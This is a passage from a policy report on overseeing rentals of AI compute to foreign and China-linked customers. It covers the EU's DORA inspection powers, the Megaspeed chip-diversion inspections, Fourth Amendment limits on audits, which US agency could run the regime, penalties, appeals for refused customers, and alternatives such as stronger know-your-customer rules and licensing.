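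The European Union has stronger powers over some of the same cloud companies, but those powers are meant to keep banks running when their technology fails. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's financial authorities designate critical suppliers. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

One of the authorities then acts as lead overseer for each supplier. It can demand documents, copy records, question staff, enter business premises and seal rooms or files during an inspection. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. Suppliers also pay fees to cover the cost of oversight.

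The overseer has less power to act on its findings. It issues recommendations, which a supplier can decline if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can then make banks stop using the service. Outside the EU, the overseer may inspect a site only if the supplier consents and the local authorities do not object.

The European law shows that large cloud companies can operate under a legal duty to admit inspectors. Inspectors have had no reason to count a tenant's chips, so there is no evidence yet on whether they can. Even with its large market, the EU limited foreign visits and did not claim a right to enter a data centre in Virginia.

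### What inspectors found and missed at Megaspeed

The best-documented attempt to inspect a large overseas compute provider involved Megaspeed. The company bought Nvidia servers, installed at least some of them in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes this business as generally legal at the time. US officials suspect that some of the chips ended up in China, which would have been illegal. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

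BIS inspectors visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in late 2024 and found servers still in their crates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. This gave BIS reason to worry, because the servers might have been waiting for shipment elsewhere, though they might simply have been waiting for installation. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that US authorities also requested records on Megaspeed in late 2024.

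In May 2025, BIS asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A month later, its agents carried out an end-use check with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed the company's chief executive. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave this account in a joint statement, which does not include the number of chips the agents saw. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month.

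Megaspeed was still importing chips in November 2025, when it brought at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes these figures from a Bloomberg investigation of Malaysian trade records. Customs data therefore showed imports that a visit in June could not have revealed.

Nvidia also carried out its own inspections. Grunewald puts Megaspeed's imports at at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's audit found about 86,000 of them. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it gave no number. Stanciuc describes the gap of 50,000 differently, saying that Nvidia undercounted sales through hardware partners in the figure it gave US officials. Whichever version is right, two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia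 said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

Nvidia's chief executive told senators in December 2026 that its teams had found no evidence of diversion in Malaysia. But he also said that the company's lawyer had halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Nvidia could refuse further sales, but it had no right to open the boxes, which a statutory inspector with the host government's support might have had.

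Comparing records could have raised the alarm sooner than visits did. Tom's Hardware reports a gap between the data centre capacity that Megaspeed declared and the hardware it imported. At a kilowatt per chip, 136,000 chips would need at least 136 megawatts. Megaspeed's former contract at one Malaysian site was for 68.4 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Megaspeed used other sites too, so these two figures alone prove nothing. Grunewald makes a similar comparison for a Bangkok company whose reported purchases would have needed over 100 megawatts, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity.

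Sales records alone could have misled an auditor. Prosecutors allege, in an indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026, that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. Farrell (2026) reports in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* that some of the servers contained export-controlled Blackwell chips. If the allegation is true, the seller's books would have listed a Japanese customer, and an auditor would have had to compare those books with import records from the country where the servers arrived.

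Checking ownership also depended mainly on documents. Nvidia said that Megaspeed had no shareholders in China, while Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to connect the company to past Chinese state investment. To learn which servers Alibaba was using, an inspector would have needed Megaspeed's rental contracts and usage logs, because even a perfect count of the servers would not have shown this.

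### What the US Constitution requires

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The Defense Production Act already lets the president demand information and inspect premises, but inspections under that or any other statute must comply with the amendment.

The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts under a state law. The Court upheld the law and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and surprise inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The law must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting when, where and what officials may search.

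Compute providers probably do not qualify as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although cities had long licensed and regulated them, and cloud companies have a much shorter history of regulation. The government could argue that advanced chips resemble firearms because their misuse is dangerous and export law controls them, but building a regime on that argument would be unwise.

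*Patel* matters more for records. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show them to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the requirement to show the records, by five votes to four, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. Nobody in the case disputed the duty to keep the records. The Court added that the city could obtain them with simple subpoenas, which a hotel could challenge before complying.

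Routine reports could face a similar challenge. In 2019, a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb and similar companies hand over data on nearly all their local hosts every month. He thought it probably violated the companies' own Fourth Amendment rights. A compute-access regime is easier to defend because it covers a small number of very large commercial customers and requires only a few facts about each. But the case is another reason to keep the reporting threshold high.

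The government can get a warrant for a site inspection without suspecting anyone of a violation. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant, but that a judge may grant one if the inspector chose the site under a neutral plan, such as random selection. An official can apply without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

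A statute for audits of American providers should therefore:

- let the supervisor request records by subpoena, with a short period in which the provider can object to a judge or independent hearing officer
- forbid the provider to alter or delete the records in the meantime
- require a warrant for a site visit if the provider refuses entry, based on a published plan or on specific suspicion
- define what inspectors may look at, such as chips, cabling, meters and usage logs
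- require a full search warrant, based on probable cause, for a customer's code, data or model

These conditions would do little to weaken the regime. A few days' delay makes no difference to an invoice, and nobody can move 8,000 installed chips overnight. Delay is a more serious problem for workload evidence, because a customer can stop or disguise a job in minutes. The simplest solution is to require providers to record usage continuously for large rentals and keep the readings for inspectors to examine afterwards.

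Malaysian sovereignty, not the Fourth Amendment, is the obstacle to inspecting a Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia. Overcoming it would require a licence condition or an agreement between governments.

### Government inspectors or private auditors?

Governments often lack the staff and knowledge to audit cloud companies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud Certification and Auditing* calls such audits resource-intensive and notes that the people who build and run the technology have the most expertise. It also warns that officials and private auditors may apply the same requirements inconsistently if their roles are unclear.

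Private auditors already do much of this work. Under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, accredited private assessors test a provider's security, and the provider usually pays them. Private firms could probably handle the routine parts of a compute-access regime, such as reconciling chip-hours with invoices and testing ownership checks. They would also have easier access abroad, because a data centre in Osaka can admit an accounting firm under an ordinary contract, while a visit by American officials requires diplomatic arrangements.

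Auditors may go easy on the companies that hire them. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

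Auditors counting chips in Virginia would face incentives similar to those of auditors measuring smoke in Gujarat. The supervisor should assign auditors, rotate them, repeat a sample of their work and bar them from selling other services to the same provider. Providers could pay for the audits through a common fund. A charge of one cent per chip-hour, or half a per cent of a $2 price, would raise about $173,000 from each of the Singapore company's four orders. Congress would have to authorise the charge.

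Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed involved a worse conflict of interest than an ordinary audit does. The chips at issue were worth at least $4.6 billion, and finding them missing would have embarrassed Nvidia and lost it a major customer. A chipmaker can help an inspector read serial numbers or recognise its hardware, but someone else should decide whether the count is complete.

Using private auditors would not exempt the government from constitutional limits on searches. When federal rules required or encouraged private railway companies to test their workers for drugs, the Supreme Court treated the tests as government searches. A provider could argue that an audit it is legally required to allow is also a government search. Auditors would also see trade secrets belonging to several competing AI developers, so they would need strict confidentiality rules and penalties for leaks.

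Government inspectors should keep the tasks that involve suspicion or compulsion, including surprise visits, handling workload evidence and any case that might end in prosecution. They should also audit any provider that is under investigation. In November 2026, the company at the centre of the Nvidia controversy announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Such an audit would be much more credible if the company had no say in choosing the auditor.

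## Who would run it, and how would it work across borders?

Someone has to receive the threshold reports, assign the auditors and act when a provider breaks the rules. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes that cloud providers verify their customers and report to "federal authorities". At least four bodies could fill that role. The table compares BIS, a reporting unit like FinCEN, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, a small office within the standards institute NIST) and a new agency. The ratings are judgements.

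| | Legal powers | Technical staff | Access to intelligence | Independence from industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Strong: licences, records, fines, the Entity List | Some chip specialists | Good, through joint licensing decisions with other departments | Mixed, because the Commerce Department also promotes exports |
| Reporting unit | Can only receive, analyse and pass on reports | Would have to hire them | Good, if its analysts have security clearances | Fairly good, since it grants no licences |
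| CAISI | Almost none | Strong on AI models | Some, through joint testing work | Weak, because it relies on developers' cooperation |
| New agency | Whatever Congress grants | Would start from nothing | Would have to negotiate it | Potentially the best |

### Does BIS have enough people?

BIS has the best legal position and too few staff. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) lists a 2026 budget of $122 million for the enforcement unit, with 299 positions and 25 officials overseas. Kessler asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas in fiscal 2027. Malaysia alone has 117 data centres (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026).

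BIS as a whole received $235 million for fiscal 2026 and requested $450 million for 2027, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* says the request would pay for 1,077 positions. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce.

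Reading threshold reports would take only a small part of this staff. If providers filed 2,000 reports a year and each took an analyst two days, the work would take 4,000 working days a year. That would require about 18 analysts, equal to 6 per cent of the enforcement unit's present size. Inspections and investigations would need more people, especially abroad.

BIS's Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services could take on the work. It keeps foreign adversaries' technology out of American supply chains, and it produced the 2024 customer-identification proposal. The office now spends most of its time on restrictions on Chinese technology in cars. Kessler expects that work to become routine and says BIS will then consider rules for other sectors, but he requested no increase for the office.

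The regulator's independence from trade negotiations may matter as much as its independence from industry. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes how the United States suspended newly expanded export controls partly to keep its supply of Chinese rare earths. A president could bargain away a reporting duty in the same way unless Congress had written it into law.

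### The other candidates

A unit that only analyses reports could not grant or refuse licences, so companies might trust it with their trade secrets. FinCEN is only a partial example because it also writes rules and fines banks. A unit limited to analysis would have to pass each case to BIS or a prosecutor, who might start the inquiry again. The delay could last for much of a 90-day rental.

CAISI's staff probably know more about AI training than BIS's do. The Commerce Department set up the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it has tested models largely under voluntary agreements with developers. Developers would have reason to share less with testers who could also penalise their cloud providers. CAISI could instead maintain the table that converts chips into H100-equivalents and test the software that detects training. It could do both without customers' names.

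Congress could give a new agency all the necessary powers, as it did when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license and inspect reactors. But hiring staff and writing rules would take years, and the agency would at first supervise only a few dozen large providers. Its independence from the White House would also be hard to guarantee, since the Supreme Court has recently cut back Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal.

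The best arrangement is probably a reporting unit inside BIS that has its own budget, is separate from the licensing staff, and borrows technical help from CAISI. Egan and Heim also put their proposed unit in the Commerce Department. The case for a new agency would be stronger if Congress decided to supervise large American developers as well as foreign tenants.

### Who is responsible for the November rule?

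The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not always control its own rules. It announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release, but gave no reason. This may have been an exception, since the rule came out days after the allegations about Nvidia and Megaspeed became a scandal.

The arrangement still divides responsibility. People outside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the rule's wording, but BIS decides the licence applications and lists two of its own officials to answer questions about the rule. A data centre might ask them, for example, whether BIS counts several Chinese tenants together. Foreign governments have similar questions. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported two days after the announcement that Malaysia wanted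 Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule treats data-centre services to third parties.

A statute for a compute-access regime should make one agency responsible for writing, interpreting and enforcing the rules. Other departments could comment on drafts and supply intelligence.

### From correction orders to prosecution

Most violations would probably be late forms and miscounted hours, so penalties should start low. The table matches four steps with existing powers. ECRA, the export statute, and IEEPA, the emergency statute, have almost the same maximum penalties.

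| Step | Example | Current maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Correction order | A provider miscounts a customer's chip-hours | No general power; BIS can negotiate audits and other remedies in a settlement |
| Civil fine | A provider leaves an 8,000-chip contract out of its reports | $300,000 per violation under ECRA (about $374,000 after the 2025 inflation adjustment) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater |
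| Loss of access to chips | A foreign data centre keeps serving a barred customer | Entity List or an order denying export privileges; temporary denial orders normally last up to 180 days, and BIS can renew them |
| Prosecution | A manager wilfully falsifies records | $1 million per violation, and 20 years in prison for individuals |

These maximums apply only if the duty is imposed under ECRA or IEEPA. A provider that ignored a Defense Production Act survey would face the $10,000 fine.

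The maximum fine would depend heavily on how BIS values a transaction. If the Japanese data centre served the Singapore company without a licence, BIS could treat the transaction as the rental, worth about $35 million, or as the transfer of the chips to a new use. At roughly $30,000 each, 8,000 H100s are worth $240 million, so the maximum fine could be $69 million or $480 million. A new statute should specify that fines for reporting violations are based on the rental value.

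BIS has recently become more willing to impose large fines. Kessler says its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. One settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, was for $252 million, more than the bureau's budget for fiscal 2026.

A small foreign provider would fear losing access to chips more than any other penalty. That threat isn't credible against Amazon or Microsoft, because carrying it out would hurt thousands of innocent customers and much of the American AI industry. An order to stop taking new large tenants at one site would be a more credible threat against the largest companies.

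### What could a refused customer do?

If BIS told the two American providers to refuse the Singapore company because a classified report linked its parent to the Chinese military, current export procedures would give the company few ways to object. When BIS intends to refuse a licence, it tells the applicant, who has 20 days to respond and can later appeal to a senior Commerce Department official. But for a rented cluster abroad, the applicant would usually be the data centre or the chip supplier rather than the company renting it. A company on the Entity List can ask the committee that listed it to remove it, but cannot appeal the committee's decision within the government.

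A similar dispute arose in 2012, when President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind-farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government could keep the classified evidence secret, but should have told the company about its decision, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

The Singapore company would have a weaker claim than Ralls did. American courts have generally not extended the constitutional right to due process to foreign organisations with no property or presence in the United States. The company could argue that a signed contract for chips in Virginia counts as property in the United States. It could not make that argument if the provider turned it away before signing a contract.

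Congress could give customers these rights by statute:

- written notice within five days that the government ordered the refusal, with the unclassified reasons
- a chance to correct errors, such as the wrong parent company
- a decision within 15 days of an appeal, from someone who took no part in the first one
- a security-cleared lawyer who can examine the secret evidence and challenge it

Britain already uses such lawyers, called special advocates, in some immigration and national-security cases. Once they have seen the secret evidence, they normally cannot discuss it with the person they represent, so they may not learn of an innocent explanation. Still, they can notice that a report is old or concerns another company with a similar name. The deadlines matter because winning six months after the chips were needed does not help the customer.

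Providers may also refuse customers on their own initiative to avoid trouble. Banks often do this, and regulators call it "de-risking". A customer should at least be able to find out whether the government ordered the refusal, because if the decision was commercial, the customer can go to another provider.

### Foreign sites, foreign providers and resellers

An American cloud company can own an overseas data centre through a branch or a local subsidiary, but the 2024 proposal covered only branches. Congress could cover subsidiaries too by making the American parent responsible for any it controls, as it did in 2012 for dealings with Iran.

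A provider with no American owner is harder for BIS to regulate, but BIS can attach reporting conditions to the provider's chip licences and threaten its future supplies. Tan notes that BIS had long been able to attach such conditions but had not used them to restrict cloud access. The November rule also puts pressure on host governments, because BIS may downgrade the export status of a country that tolerates evasion.

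Resellers create a different problem, because the company that owns the chips may not know who uses them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, licences for exporting Nvidia's H200 to China already require the licensee to identify and document downstream users and restrict resale. A compute-access regime could also require resellers to account for every chip-hour they buy, naming each customer above the reporting threshold and giving a single total for the rest. A reseller that bought 17.3 million chip-hours but could account for only 9 million would have to explain where the other 8.3 million went.

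Resellers will not want to show their customer lists to a provider that could take those customers. They could instead send the names directly to the supervisor, while the provider reported only the total compute it had sold them. The contract would have to require the same reporting from any further reseller.

### When reporting breaks another country's law

A report that American law requires may be illegal in another country. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about individuals, so it would matter mainly for the names of beneficial owners. Under the GDPR, a foreign court or agency's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, unless the company has another lawful ground for the transfer. The number of chips a company rents is not personal data, but the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to guard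 against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with EU or member state law.

China's rules are stricter. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The Singapore company's parent might say that the law prevents it from documenting its owners. The provider would then have to either turn away a $35 million customer or report that it could not verify the parent.

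A short form avoids some of these conflicts. If it contains only corporate names, chip-hours and sites, few privacy laws will apply. The provider could check individual owners' documents locally and leave their names off the form.

Foreign governments will also want to know what else the US government could do with the reports. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. A promise to use the reports only for compute oversight would be easier to believe if it were part of an agreement between governments.

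### Do customers move when access tightens?

*Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that Chinese firms might turn to overseas clouds if export controls left them with much worse chips at home. This is roughly what happened. Tan mentions INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

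Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025, taking 60 hard drives of data to a data centre where their employer had rented about 300 servers. The article says that data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from 10 megawatts of working computer load in 2021 to 900 in 2025. It estimates that about three-quarters of the compute Chinese companies can reach remotely is in South-East Asia.

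Since the November rule, there have been early signs of another move. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) cites four people who said the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Huxiu relays a report that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million lease of Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia.

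Lenders are also hesitating. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays or extra reviews, though nobody had reported a cancelled deal. A former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity contracted in South-East Asia "may not happen". He explained that operators may have contracted early for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, with half of that capacity reserved for Chinese clients.

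A few weeks of news cannot show how far this will go. The November rule isn't the only cause, since Beijing was already pressing its technology companies to use Chinese chips, according to Tan. He also describes a severe short-term shortage of Chinese AI chips for export, so data centres in Malaysia or Thailand could not easily replace Nvidia chips with Huawei ones.

Most of this evidence concerns rules that restrict access to chips. A compute-access regime would mainly require customers to provide information, and a customer that can keep its cluster by naming its parent company has less reason to leave. However, the customers most likely to leave over a reporting duty are those with information they want to hide.

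Chinese companies could turn to the American data centres that the November rule leaves out. Tan expects that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage them to rent in the United States, and thinks it makes sense to deal with both routes together. He suggests strict customer checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, with audits once a renter passes a compute threshold. Some analysts he cites worry that the cost of vetting customers would push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. This is less of a concern if the regime covers only very large rentals.

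Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control. It recommends several layers of control, including compute thresholds, checks on who accesses advanced systems through the cloud, and limits on how people can use finished models. A customer that avoids one layer may still run into another, but each layer needs its own rules and staff.

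### What the affected countries have said

Malaysia has the most at stake in South-East Asia. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit, according to Mustaffa. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, as saying that operators should follow the new restrictions. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, data centres were told, on his ministry's instructions, not to host or serve them.

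On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar ones on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His examples were about making and exporting chips, so it is unclear how he would treat a Chinese company renting chips in Johor.

The other governments in the region have been cautious. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, quotes Singapore as saying it does not condone companies using their links with it to get around other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said her country did not want to become a transshipment hub and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its likely effects.

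China opposes the rule, which its foreign ministry called economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The threat is serious because China restricted rare-earth exports after an earlier expansion of US controls. Tan says China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

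### Shared standards and allied audits

Malaysia may soon collect some of the same information for its own purposes. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes a possible law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. The government wants applicants to disclose who will operate a site, where it is and how many chips they are bringing in. Johari said at the time that he saw no law under which to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian unit if it had bought the chips for its own data centres.

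Malaysia's records don't cover the cloud customers who use the chips. If Malaysia also recorded each large customer's parent company and chip-hours, and shared them with the US government, it could supply the third report needed to put the Singapore company in the top tier.

Governments would first have to agree on a reporting threshold, a unit of compute and a test for identifying a customer's ultimate parent company. Without a shared test for the parent, a company could count as Singaporean in one register and Chinese in another. Each country could then audit its own data centres and share the results, so that American officials wouldn't have to inspect every site in Osaka or Johor.

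Financial auditing offers a precedent. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, and it can rely on a foreign regulator's work if that regulator is independent enough. China blocked the board's inspections for more than a decade, then allowed them in 2022 after Congress threatened to expel Chinese companies from American exchanges. For compute, the equivalent threat would be losing access to chips, and countries with reliable audits could get faster licences in return.

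American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. That work concerned a few manufacturers in two allied countries, while data centres can open almost anywhere with enough electricity. A first agreement among the United States, Japan, Malaysia and Singapore would cover all four of the Singapore company's orders. Malaysia might accept this more readily than a licence rule, since its data centres could keep their Chinese customers as long as they reported them.

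## Would a separate category do better than extending the rules that exist?

A compute-access regime would need a new statute, a unit to run it and agreements with other governments. Congress and the Commerce Department could avoid much of that work by finishing the 2024 customer-identification rule and making it stricter, or by extending export licences to rentals inside the United States. They could also leave the matter to providers' contracts and voluntary checks.

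The table shows how each route would handle the Singapore company's order if the November export rule stays in force. BIS would then learn about the 16,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and Japan under every route, so the routes differ mainly in how they treat the 16,000 in the United States. The stronger KYC rule is assumed to trace parent companies, which the 2024 version might not do.

| Route | Known before access | Known during use | Who can stop the rental | Cost |
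|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger KYC rule | Each American provider knows the company and its Chinese parent | Billing data, which stay with each provider | The provider, if it cannot verify the customer; the Commerce Department, probably too late | $270,672 to $171.7 million a year for all providers, by BIS's estimate for the 2024 version |
| Wider licensing | BIS knows the parent, chips and declared purpose for all four orders | Whatever the licence conditions require | BIS, before the rental starts | Half an hour per application officially, plus the wait; $69 million in lost American sales if BIS refuses |
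| Compute-access regime | The supervisor knows the parent, the declared purpose and the total | Chip-hours, and probably whether the chips are training a model | The provider; BIS only if it has a separate power | Perhaps $12 million a year for reports, plus audits |
| Contracts and voluntary checks | Whatever each provider asks | Billing data, which stay with each provider | The provider, under its contract | Whatever each provider chooses to spend |

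### Stronger identity checks

The best argument for improving KYC first is that everything else depends on it. A licence or a usage report is of little value if it names the wrong parent company. BIS could also finish the identity checks under Trump's 2021 order without waiting for Congress.

Cloud companies were once fairly open to verifying customers. When BIS asked for early views in 2021, it received 21 comments, and it said the commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers. The detailed 2024 proposal drew nearly 500 comments, according to *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman), and the industry was much less supportive. BSA, a software trade group, wanted a rule aimed more narrowly at foreign ownership. Microsoft asked BIS to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman 2024, *Microsoft argues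 for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud companies, acknowledged the national security concerns behind the rule.

These companies have an interest in avoiding costs. But ITIF, which agreed with the aim of stopping foreign hackers, also expected the government's approach to be ineffective. That criticism applies less to large AI rentals, where the bigger problem is that nobody would add up the orders even if every identity check worked.

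#### What the official estimate counts

BIS's cost estimate for the 2024 rule works out at about $10,800 a year for each of 25 providers at the low end, and $93,500 for each of 1,837 at the high end. Running the checks ($71.5 million) and updating the written programmes ($72.8 million) make up about 84 per cent of the high-end total. BIS assumes providers might update the programmes three times a year.

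BIS allows 20 minutes to identify a customer, verify the details and record them. That may be enough for a small account, but not for tracing the owners of a Chinese parent company. Even if the work took 100 hours at $200 an hour, it would cost $20,000, or 0.06 per cent of one of the Singapore company's $35 million orders. The cost of identity checks is therefore a good reason to exempt small customers, but not large ones.

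BIS based its estimate on staff hours multiplied by wages, which leaves out new software, secure storage and customers who go elsewhere. It also excluded what foreign resellers would spend on their own programmes, because it did not know how many resellers there were. BIS lacked the data to put a money value on the benefits, so the estimate cannot show whether the rule would be worth its cost. The $409,200 figure for the government's own costs also appears to be wrong, because the inputs BIS lists (500 notifications, two staff, ten hours each at $102.30 an hour) come to about $1.02 million.

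### Licensing rentals inside the United States

Backers of the Remote Access Security Act think it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its rental. A letter to Senate leaders from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and three other signatories adds a better argument. It cites a Georgetown University study of thousands of the Chinese military's AI contracts, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. A cloud provider therefore could not identify the risky customers by looking for defence companies. The Singapore company's parent might have an ordinary KYC file and still supply the army. BIS is better placed to decide because it has intelligence that providers lack. But the study does not show how many of those suppliers used rented American chips.

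The letter tells senators that the bill creates no new export restrictions, which is true of the text because BIS would still have to write a rule. But FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), another advocacy group's endorsement, argues that closing the loophole "requires prohibiting such access" and imposing KYC duties on providers. Senators would be voting on a power whose effects supporters describe quite differently.

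If BIS required licences for American data centres too, it would receive four applications naming the same Chinese parent. It could add up the 32,000 chips, then either refuse the order or approve it on condition that the providers report chip-hours every month. A licence with that condition would give BIS all the information in a threshold report, and BIS could also refuse the licence. For customers linked to China, this is a serious argument against a separate category.

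The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that the standard licence application form takes 29.7 minutes. That is an average across exporters of all kinds, so it is a poor guide to the time a data centre would need if it had to document a tenant's ownership. It also excludes the wait for a decision. A 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to resolve an application, not counting pauses while officials wait for information. The Singapore company's wait for permission could therefore be as long as the period for which it wants to use the chips.

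#### The case for keeping access open

Jensen Huang told the Senate that remote access was a "feature" of earlier policy. This fits Nvidia's wider argument, as Tan explains it, that foreign developers who can use American compute stay dependent on American technology. Tan adds that the government can cut off cloud access only once, and that doing so early, for a small gain, would give up a threat that might matter more in a crisis. He also points out that INF Tech's chips in Indonesia were enough to fine-tune a leading model but far too few to train a new one.

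A lot of money may be at stake. Rogelberg cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that China's spending on compute in American data centres will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that ByteDance, the largest such customer, rents about 150,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, which would cost about $2.6 billion a year at $2 a chip-hour. SemiAnalysis may be counting multi-year contracts or whole data centre campuses.

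The dependence argument is more convincing for a bank in Brazil than for China's largest AI companies, which compete with American developers and are under pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips. It also has little support on the Senate Banking Committee. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, calls Chinese developers' remote use of American chips in South-East Asia "unacceptable" in the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Outside Congress, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged members to pass a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

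Tan's point about using the threat only once seems stronger, and it supports reporting at least as much as doing nothing. With reporting, the government could leave the rentals alone and still learn which Chinese companies depend on them. It would need that information to judge how much the threat was worth.

### Relying on contracts

In April 2024, SIIA (2024) and other industry associations asked the Commerce Department to put less weight on customer identification and more on programmes to deter abuse, backed by shared best practices. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes a joint study with the Cyber Threat Alliance of how providers might run such programmes as a consortium.

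This approach has advantages. A provider can suspend an account within minutes under its own terms, while a regulator has to gather evidence and hear objections. A consortium can also revise its warning signs faster than an agency can amend a rule. Providers also do not have to build the stores of personal data that worry the Global Network Initiative, which expects such stores to attract government demands and hackers.

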